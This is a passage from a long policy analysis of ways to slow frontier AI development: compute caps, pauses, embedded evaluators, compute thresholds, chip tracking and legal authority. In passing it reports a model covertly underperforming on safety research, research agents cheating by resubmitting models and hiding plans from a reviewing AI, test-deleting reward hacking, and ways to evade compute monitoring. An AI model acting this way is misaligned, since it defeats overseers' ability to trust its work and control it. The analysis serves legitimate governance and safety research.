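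A California bill, SB 27, would impose both a cap and a lag from 1 April 2027. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December, and it doesn't yet give the size of the cap or the length of the lag. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that "quite optimistically" it might buy a year or so. But both rules exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They suspect that a new model just below that limit can already beat the older, larger models that researchers would be allowed to use under a lag of several months. If so, companies could do their research with small new models, and the lag would buy very little time.

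The start date is also a problem, because Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027, a month after the rules would take effect. The rules would add no time if the period they are meant to lengthen ended before they took effect.

Professional forecasters at the Swift Centre gave deliberate pacing a 19 percent chance of delaying Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. They doubt that anyone will adopt measures strong enough to make a big difference.

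### Calero's case against an early pause

Felipe Calero isn't sure that slowing AI will ever be desirable, but in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* he argues that a short pause wastes the delay it creates. He wants to maximise the time spent in a "critical window", when AI is advanced enough for preparation to be most effective but not yet seriously dangerous.

Suppose companies would enter the window in January 2028 and leave it in July 2028. If they paused for the second half of 2027, they would enter in July 2028 and leave in January 2029. If they instead slowed to half speed in January 2028, they would also leave in January 2029. Either rule would delay dangerous AI by six months, but the pause would keep the time companies spend in the window at six months, while the slowdown would double it to twelve.

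The pause could even shorten the window. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while training was paused. This would create an overhang, meaning unused potential for a sudden jump. If companies were still catching up when they reached the window, they would pass through it faster than if they had never paused.

Calero would therefore use several limits that officials could tighten or loosen as they learned more:

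1. A hard cap on the compute each company can spend on research in a year.
2. A tax that rises as a company approaches the cap.
3. A separate cap on the compute for a single training run.

The hard cap is for sudden dangers, such as losing control of a model. The tax suits harms that grow more gradually and lets the most valuable research continue. Limits on research take a while to slow capabilities, so the third limit stops a company from using its whole allowance for one giant training run in the meantime. Companies with an approved safety case could get a higher research cap. For unemployment, Calero separately suggests a tax on the use of AI that rises with the AI's capability, since job losses depend more on how widely people use AI than on how fast it improves.

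His argument is strong against the six-month pause requested in 2023, because GPT-4 was a long way from automating AI research and almost all of the extra time would have come too early. It is weaker against the immediate pause that Lifland wants. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, companies may already be in the critical window or about to enter it, and a pause during that window would lengthen it.

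Calero accepts that a pause could be right if harm increased very suddenly with capability, if there were no reliable warning signs, or if preparation took so long that only a complete stop would allow enough time. Scher and colleagues believe something close to all three, so they could accept Calero's reasoning about windows and still want a halt. They and Calero disagree mostly about whether anyone could recognise the window in time to slow down.

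### Access and build restrictions on the same measure

The projections above don't cover limits on who may use or build AI, so the estimates here are inferred from the same figures rather than simulated.

An access restriction that doesn't apply to a company's own researchers would barely delay the first dangerous model and could even bring it sooner. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers. If it lost half of those customers and gave their chips to its researchers, its research compute would grow by about 15 percent and progress would be about 11 percent faster. A year's progress would take a little under eleven months. Lost revenue would slow progress, but that effect would probably take longer to appear.

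For two weeks, the June order kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's best models. Making every researcher wait 14 days for each new model would delay progress by a total of about two weeks by the time AI can automate research. The June order affected only some researchers, and only once, so it probably delayed progress by a day or two at most.

Safety gates fall in between. A gate that applies only to public release would have about the same effect on capabilities as an access restriction. A gate on internal use works more like a waiting period whose length depends on how long reviewers take. If they took 60 days to review each model, the gate would buy about as much time as a 60-day waiting period.

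Chip controls on China could even bring the first dangerous model sooner, by leaving more chips for American companies. If those companies got 10 percent more research compute, they would progress about 8 percent faster. A year's progress would then take them nearly four weeks less, which would cancel out most of the time gained from a 14-day waiting period.

A worldwide limit on chips could be one of the most effective measures, if governments imposed it early enough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple theoretical model in which, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. If that length now doubles every seven months, it would instead double every fourteen, and three doublings would take 42 months rather than 21.

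But the result assumes that software improvements alone can't keep accelerating progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they plausibly could. Once AI can do all AI research, it might produce much better AI within months, without any new chips. A limit on new chips would then be too late, and governments would have to restrict how companies use the chips they already have.

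## Whether safety research could use the time

Extra time makes AI safer only if safety research advances further than capabilities do in that time. Safety researchers may achieve less in a year without frontier models to work on than in three months with them.

### Would a year or two be enough?

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have wasted the time, because that year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports him by reporting this behavior in an OpenAI model. GPT-4 could do so little research that nobody could have caught it doing the same. Researchers can now look for the cause and test whether different training stops the behavior, which is the kind of work Amodei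 wants an extra year or two for.

Lifland thinks the research would take many years, even with help from AI, and he calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous". He and Amodei disagree partly about the goal. In September, Amodei hoped to "greatly reduce the risk", whereas Lifland wants high confidence that superintelligent AI would be safe. A year of research that cut the risk from 40 percent to 20 percent would meet Amodei's September goal but not Lifland's. By November, however, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which is much closer to Lifland's standard and would probably take longer to achieve.

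They also disagree about how much work remains and how much AI can speed it up. If people alone would need five more years to make superintelligent AI safe, and AI doubled their speed, they would finish in two and a half. If they would need thirty years, the same help would cut that to fifteen, and finishing in two would require them to work fifteen times as fast.

People who don't trust AI to help would need a much longer pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, so that those researchers can solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them, wait for the enhanced people, and then wait for their research. Copying human brains in software might be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer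 than 500 people work directly on that. He would rather bet on AI to do alignment research, because he considers human researchers "too scarce and slow".

### Ten failures that AI can reduce

The best evidence for that bet comes from an experiment at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents tried to fix ten known faults, including deception, hallucination, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents could measure their own progress because public tests exist for all ten faults.

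For each fault, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and then train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. Its score went on a leaderboard that all five could read. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

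The score combined three to five safety tests and was zero unless the model improved on all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

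The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. But the agents were much cheaper. At roughly $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents would cost $960 for 48 hours, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn for eight hours.

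Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to what companies would need during a slowdown, when they would use existing models to make the next one safe.

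The agents proposed 1,601 methods, 39 of which involved cheating. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of these became a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

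The bigger limitation is that the agents need a good test to work towards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found significant technical shortcomings, among other problems. Nobody has a test for a failure that hasn't appeared yet. Some failures may also show up only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers could try far fewer fixes than with half-hour training runs.

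### Choosing what to research

Somebody also has to decide which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, a model had to say which proposal the researchers preferred.

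The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree with the preferred answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had too little chance to think or search the web. Still, being good at other work doesn't seem to have made these models good judges of research.

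Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and development and measured how much computing power the models' experiments used. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even at the low end the model was more efficient than the experts.

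The weakness in choosing research also appears outside safety. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Safety research probably suffers more from this weakness than capabilities research does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a capabilities researcher can train a model, measure its performance and try again, but a safety researcher can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does something terrible. Safety researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker models, and then judge what it means for the stronger one.

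Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worry that AI will get these judgements wrong in ways that people don't notice, even if it isn't trying to sabotage anything. Companies train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that human reviewers miss. The evidence can also look stronger than it is. If three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten and fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But tests designed by the same AI may share a blind spot, in which case all three could miss it one time in ten.

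In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) sensibly recommends giving AI the tasks with a measurable score and having people decide what to measure. But this limits how much AI can help. If measurable tasks make up half of safety research and AI does them instantly, research will go only twice as fast. For it to go fifteen times as fast, AI would have to take over more than nine-tenths of the work. Current evidence doesn't support that, so if decades of work remain, Lifland is right that a year or two is far too short. The time could still be very useful for working on faults that researchers already know how to measure.

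### Stopping one kind of research and allowing another

Carlsmith points out that rules meant to give researchers time must stop dangerous work, let safety research continue, and provide a way to approve the next step when it is safe enough. Ideally, they would also let people keep using harmless kinds of AI.

Rules that do only some of these can waste the time. If a government allows safety research but has no way to approve anything, the research could succeed and the halt would still continue until a new government or a rival ended it for some other reason. If AI is to do much of the research, researchers will also need plenty of compute and permission to use capable models, which a strict limit on research compute or on new models could take away.

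The hardest part is telling safety research from capabilities research. In reward hacking, for example, which is one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Training it to repair the program instead makes it more trustworthy, but also makes it a better programmer. The company can then give it longer jobs, including work on the next model.

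The agents in that experiment could have done capabilities research with hardly any changes. If Chen and colleagues had replaced the safety tests with coding tests, the agents would have spent the same hours on the same chips making models better at coding. An inspector who saw only the company's chip records couldn't have told which kind of research they were doing.

An inspector could ask what each project was for, but companies know much more about their own research than regulators do and could label almost any improvement in reliability as safety work.

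### Making companies publish their safety research

The AI Futures Project has proposed a way around this. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results and nearly all of the code. They could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors would mostly check that companies had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was about safety.

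The rule relies on companies' self-interest. Suppose a company spends $10 million of its safety compute on finding a faster way to train models. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over every competitor, but if it has to publish, they get for free what it paid for. It would do better to spend the compute on safety, where it loses less by sharing what it learns.

This removes most of the reason to cheat, but researchers could still discover something by accident. If a safety project found a better training method, every developer in the world would get it, including Chinese ones.

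The minimum would therefore start at around 5 percent, low enough that the group could accept all of it going to capabilities research. For a company with a million chips, 5 percent is still 50,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. If the rule produced useful safety research without much progress in capabilities, the government would raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent. The group wants companies and the government to try a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, because working out the details of what to publish will take practice.

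Requiring companies to publish all their safety research may make it less useful. The most valuable safety experiments often use a company's latest training methods, because those will produce the next model. A company that had to publish everything would probably keep its best methods out of these experiments and study an older or simplified system. Researchers might then fix problems in that system rather than in the models the company plans to build.

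To limit this, the group would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see complete records and make sure the company published any progress on capabilities. But each exception would again require some of the judgement calls that publication was supposed to avoid.

The group also considers a version without compulsory publication. Auditors would check that the research was about safety and estimate how much any discoveries would improve the company's frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum to account for those improvements. Companies could use their best methods, but the auditors would need to be very good at predicting how much a discovery would help those models.

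### Which models researchers could study

Even with enough compute, researchers need suitable models. The table assumes that each rule applies alone and makes no exception for safety research.

| Rule | Safety staff inside the company | Researchers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on frontier training | Existing models, including their weights | Existing models on sale, and open-weight models |
| All compute reserved for customers | No compute for experiments | Existing models on sale, and open-weight models |
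| Nine-month limit on the age of research models | Models at least nine months old | The newest model once it is on sale |
| Access restriction on outside users | All of the company's models | The restricted model only if approved |

A pause on large training runs would still allow much of the research that Chen and colleagues did on small models. At the 400 trillion operations a second assumed earlier, half an hour on one H200 is about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Sixteen hundred such runs would total about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which even Scher and colleagues' strict agreement would require approval for a single run. But when Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8, it was further training a frontier model, which a pause would normally forbid. Researchers could still test existing models for faults, but they would need an exemption to try out fixes on them.

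Under a nine-month limit, a university laboratory could buy access to a newer model than the company's own safety staff could use, although the university wouldn't get the weights. The AI Futures Project would like an exemption for safety research. To prevent abuse, it suggests letting companies do this research only with the compute whose results they have to publish. That would make the exemption easier to police, but companies would have to stop any safety work that they needed to keep secret.

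Under an access restriction, the company's own staff could keep working, but outsiders would need an invitation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that such invitations can be valuable. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside testing group, several versions of the model three weeks before its release, including one without biological safeguards. With a separate screening layer switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks meant to catch biological misuse. SecureBio delivered its first findings within four days, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request.

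The public couldn't have run that test, because the screening in the finished product would have hidden the weakness. Even very long company reports can't replace this kind of access. Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His plan for embedded evaluators would help, but it would give access only to the few people the company lets in.

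Restrictions based on nationality can exclude researchers whom a company would invite. Besides shutting out Anthropic's own foreign staff, the June order would have required the company to get a licence before letting British staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute test Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The first exemptions went to American institutions, so they wouldn't have helped the institute.

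## What enforcement and verification would require

A rule gives safety researchers time only if companies obey it. Violations are much easier to spot when a company sells a model than when its engineers use one internally, because hardly anyone outside the company knows which models they use.

| Rule | What someone has to check | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gate at release | Whether a model is on sale | A customer account |
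| Access restriction | Who the users are | Identity documents, and customers who check their own staff |
| Waiting period, compute cap or gate on internal use | Which models the staff use and what the chips are doing | Inspectors inside a few companies |
| Domestic halt | Whether any large cluster in the country is training a model | Those inspectors, plus a register of data centres |
| Global halt | Whether anyone in the world is training a model or inventing better methods | Chip tracking, foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies |

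The cheapest rules to enforce are mostly the ones that buy the least time. To slow a company's research, somebody has to watch it.

The table covers only how to detect violations. A gate also needs people who can judge a safety case, and that requirement may be harder to meet than anything listed in the gate's row.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Many of the stricter rules apply only above a compute threshold, so that inspectors can ignore universities and small companies. A common estimate of a training run's compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

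Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run of about 6 × 10^25 operations would use six times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and 60 times the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a rule applies. An inspector can check the total afterwards against the company's chips. For this run, 100,000 chips performing 400 trillion operations a second each would need about 17 days. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists being able to calculate compute in advance and check it afterwards as reasons to base rules on it.

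The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent models don't use all of theirs. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters, its training would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the bill's threshold.

Laws also differ in which computation they count. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. A company that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning would exceed a 10²⁵ threshold only if fine-tuning counted.

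### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Better algorithms may weaken a threshold much faster than the threefold a year that Scher and colleagues cite. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions estimates of up to 60-fold a year. At those rates, developers could match the example model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 1 to 3.75 years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover smaller clusters and more people. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the whole approach would fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

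Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Each cluster can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so 300 of them could finish the example run in a year if they lost nothing to slow connections. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $150 million, which a large company or a government could afford. Barnett suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for traffic between them, though skilled developers might be able to disguise that traffic.

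A law that limits training compute can count fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover the extra compute a "reasoning" model uses when it runs for longer to give better answers. If longer runs made a permitted model dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference as well. That might be manageable if the runs needed large clusters that inspectors already watched.

Even without these problems, compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until the skill improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and updating it regularly. This works for a safety gate, because assessors can approve a harmless model that exceeds the threshold. The approach is much less suited to a long ban on training, because nobody examines the models that stay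 below the threshold.

### Inspectors inside the company

An embedded evaluator, an outsider with roughly the access of an employee, is the closest thing to an inspector at an AI company today. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example whether it monitors every copy of the model in use.

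According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

That would probably be enough to enforce a waiting period. Computer logs record which model each researcher used and when, and engineers would notice if their colleagues were getting around the rule. A cap on research compute would be somewhat harder to enforce, because evaluators would have to decide what each large job was for.

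Confirming that a model is trustworthy is harder still. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before continuing:

1. Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Demanding tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

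An evaluator can look for evidence against each claim, but finding no attempt in the logs does not prove that none occurred. The evaluator also has to trust that the logs are complete.

### Anthropic's first autumn with evaluators

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also admits that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

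On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

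METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving came from this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR, which took no payment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It estimated a speed-up of about two times, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

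METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing a better training method to prove that a slowdown was working would undermine the slowdown. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. A government inspector could see the full evidence and keep it secret, as bank examiners do.

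In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Publishing awkward findings like this is an outside evaluator's job, but the finding doesn't oblige anyone to act. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations may achieve little if they carry little weight in companies' decisions.

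OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. METR's first assessment of misbehaviour covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

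All this access is voluntary. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog worried that a company would cooperate while the findings did it no harm, then restrict access once an audit threatened to delay training. Making inspections compulsory would fix that. A good precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

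### Stopping training in one country

A domestic halt needs the same inspectors at more sites. Finding them shouldn't be very difficult in the United States, because relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power, and a cluster of 100,000 chips draws more than 100 megawatts, including servers and cooling.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. If a pause lets companies keep selling their existing models, the same cluster could serve customers in the afternoon and train a new model overnight. Training has a recognisable pattern of power and memory use, but reinforcement learning looks more like serving customers because the model generates large numbers of answers while it learns. Inspectors would probably need to see the company's records as well as its electricity use.

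A company that cheated would also have to hide it from its own staff. Hundreds of people might work on a frontier model, and any of them could report the violation. A government that wanted to cheat would have more ways to keep people quiet, which is one reason a global halt needs much more enforcement and verification.

### Finding and watching the world's chips

Chip registration starts with chips that companies have already sold. Barnett expects smuggled chips to be a particular problem because they lack proper records. Governments might refuse to open military data centres, or stockpile chips if they expected a halt. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had hidden nothing.

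New chips are much easier to track because few factories make the advanced ones. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for high-speed memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and make sure they went only to monitored data centres. Governments could also limit production at these factories, which would stop the world's stock of computing power from growing but wouldn't affect chips already in use.

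Barnett recommends preparing now. Manufacturers could build new chips that work only if their location can be verified. Governments could encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips, which has some appeal even for people who oppose a halt, because small companies would still get the computing power they need. Governments could also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated.

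Methods for monitoring what the chips do are less advanced. They are still prototypes and demonstrations, and they would have to withstand attacks by governments. If nobody trusted these methods, countries could instead switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. But people would then lose access to existing models, and most proposals for a halt try to preserve that access.

Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog found the same history less encouraging, because the American agency for those inspections dates from 1988, after decades of negotiation about weapons whose effects everybody understood.

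### Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would also restrict research. Scher's later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Finding the project at all |
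| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI that reviews code, signed statements from staff | Making sure reviewers see everything |
| Known chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, restricting chips to approved models | Much of the technology isn't ready |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for models, algorithms and data | Spies, and ideas small enough to remember |

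Whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements would be straightforward to start. Scher thinks whistleblowers and spies would be the best way to find secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

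Some of the other precedents are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, but no country has ever used that right.

Methods for checking what chips are doing need the most development. Nobody can yet reliably prove to a foreign inspector which data went into a model, and chips would have to produce proof of which model they were running without revealing its design. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but researchers can't predict well how capable a legally trained model should be. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. An AI could review a company's code for forbidden methods and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. This would work only if nobody could trick the AI or hide code from it.

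Small experiments are the biggest gap in monitoring. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that developers had used fewer than eight H100 chips to find about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Clusters that small would be legal and unmonitored under the agreement, and Scher knows of no way to find them all.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need a bigger cluster. Inspectors could review the code for every large training run and reject any that used a new method. Someone working on a small scale might still discover a better algorithm, but they would have trouble using it.

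Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If it fell to 10 percent and algorithms improved a tenth as fast, developers would need 10 to 37 years, instead of one to four, to match the example model with 10²⁴ FLOP. So research limits could be worth having even if some people broke them. That changes once AI can do the research itself, because a secret project would then need chips but very few people who might reveal it.

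A government could also use many of these mechanisms to spy on its critics or suppress legitimate research, as Scher acknowledges. The risk of such misuse is low for whistleblower programmes and high for monitoring every prompt that people send to a model.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett mainly asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to later. He describes 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

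| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that improve when they run for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, or the release of one that can survive without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
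| Possible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; countries that refuse inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

He counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous because they could produce more dangerous successors. Training such a model would be hard to undo because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and a company can't prove it has deleted them all. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to start watching very small clusters.

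Barnett gives no dates. He thinks nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act early. On its own, this reasoning could justify acting at almost any time, including ten years ago. It is much more persuasive for less burdensome steps, such as registering chips and making companies report incidents, than for a halt. But if the AI Futures Project is right that AI may automate AI research in 2027, at least one of the developments in the first row could be only months away.

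### Could the US government order a halt now?

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could make companies slow down today with little preparation. A commenter on its blog replied that no federal statute mentions frontier training runs or how companies divide their compute, so officials would have to interpret an older law broadly.

The two candidate laws for ordering a halt are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act, and a halt under either would be on weak legal ground. Presidents use the first for sanctions. It covers foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest, so it fits a chip sale to China much better than an American company training a model in Texas. The Supreme Court also ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would be wary of another new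 use. The Defense Production Act has the problems described earlier.

The government has a better case for making companies report what they are doing. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order, but a president could issue a similar one. A future regulator would then know where the largest training runs were, though the order wouldn't give anyone the power to stop them. Some states have gone further than the federal government. California requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

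Congress could pass a new law, but the same commenter expects that passing it, setting up an agency and writing the rules would take four to six years. Even after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act took about 15 months to pass. Another commenter objected that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after 11 September 2001. Both could be right, depending on the rule. Congress could write a temporary halt above a fixed compute threshold in a few pages and have it take effect at once, but licences and risk budgets would need an agency with expert staff.

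Officials might act before they have clear legal authority. Anthropic obeyed the June order on its models within hours, despite doubts about the order's legal basis. But a company facing a long halt would have much more money at stake, and so a much stronger reason to go to court.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would have to wait for better products, and a court might see the agreement as a deal to restrict supply. The companies could face criminal charges in a serious case, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

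A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed with each other to pause. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding kept the public safe from cheap, badly designed buildings, and the Court rejected that defence.

Each company can still slow down by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its pretraining run. Sharing safety research or agreeing on common tests is also less risky than agreeing on dates, because it doesn't have to limit what anyone sells. But a company that slows down alone can't be sure its rivals will follow, and asking them to promise may create an illegal agreement.

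The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers work together during the pandemic. A president could try using it for an agreement to slow AI development, though a court might doubt that Congress meant it for holding a product back. A law requiring every company to slow down would be legally safer, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with one another.

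## What rivals would do, and what happens when a slowdown ends

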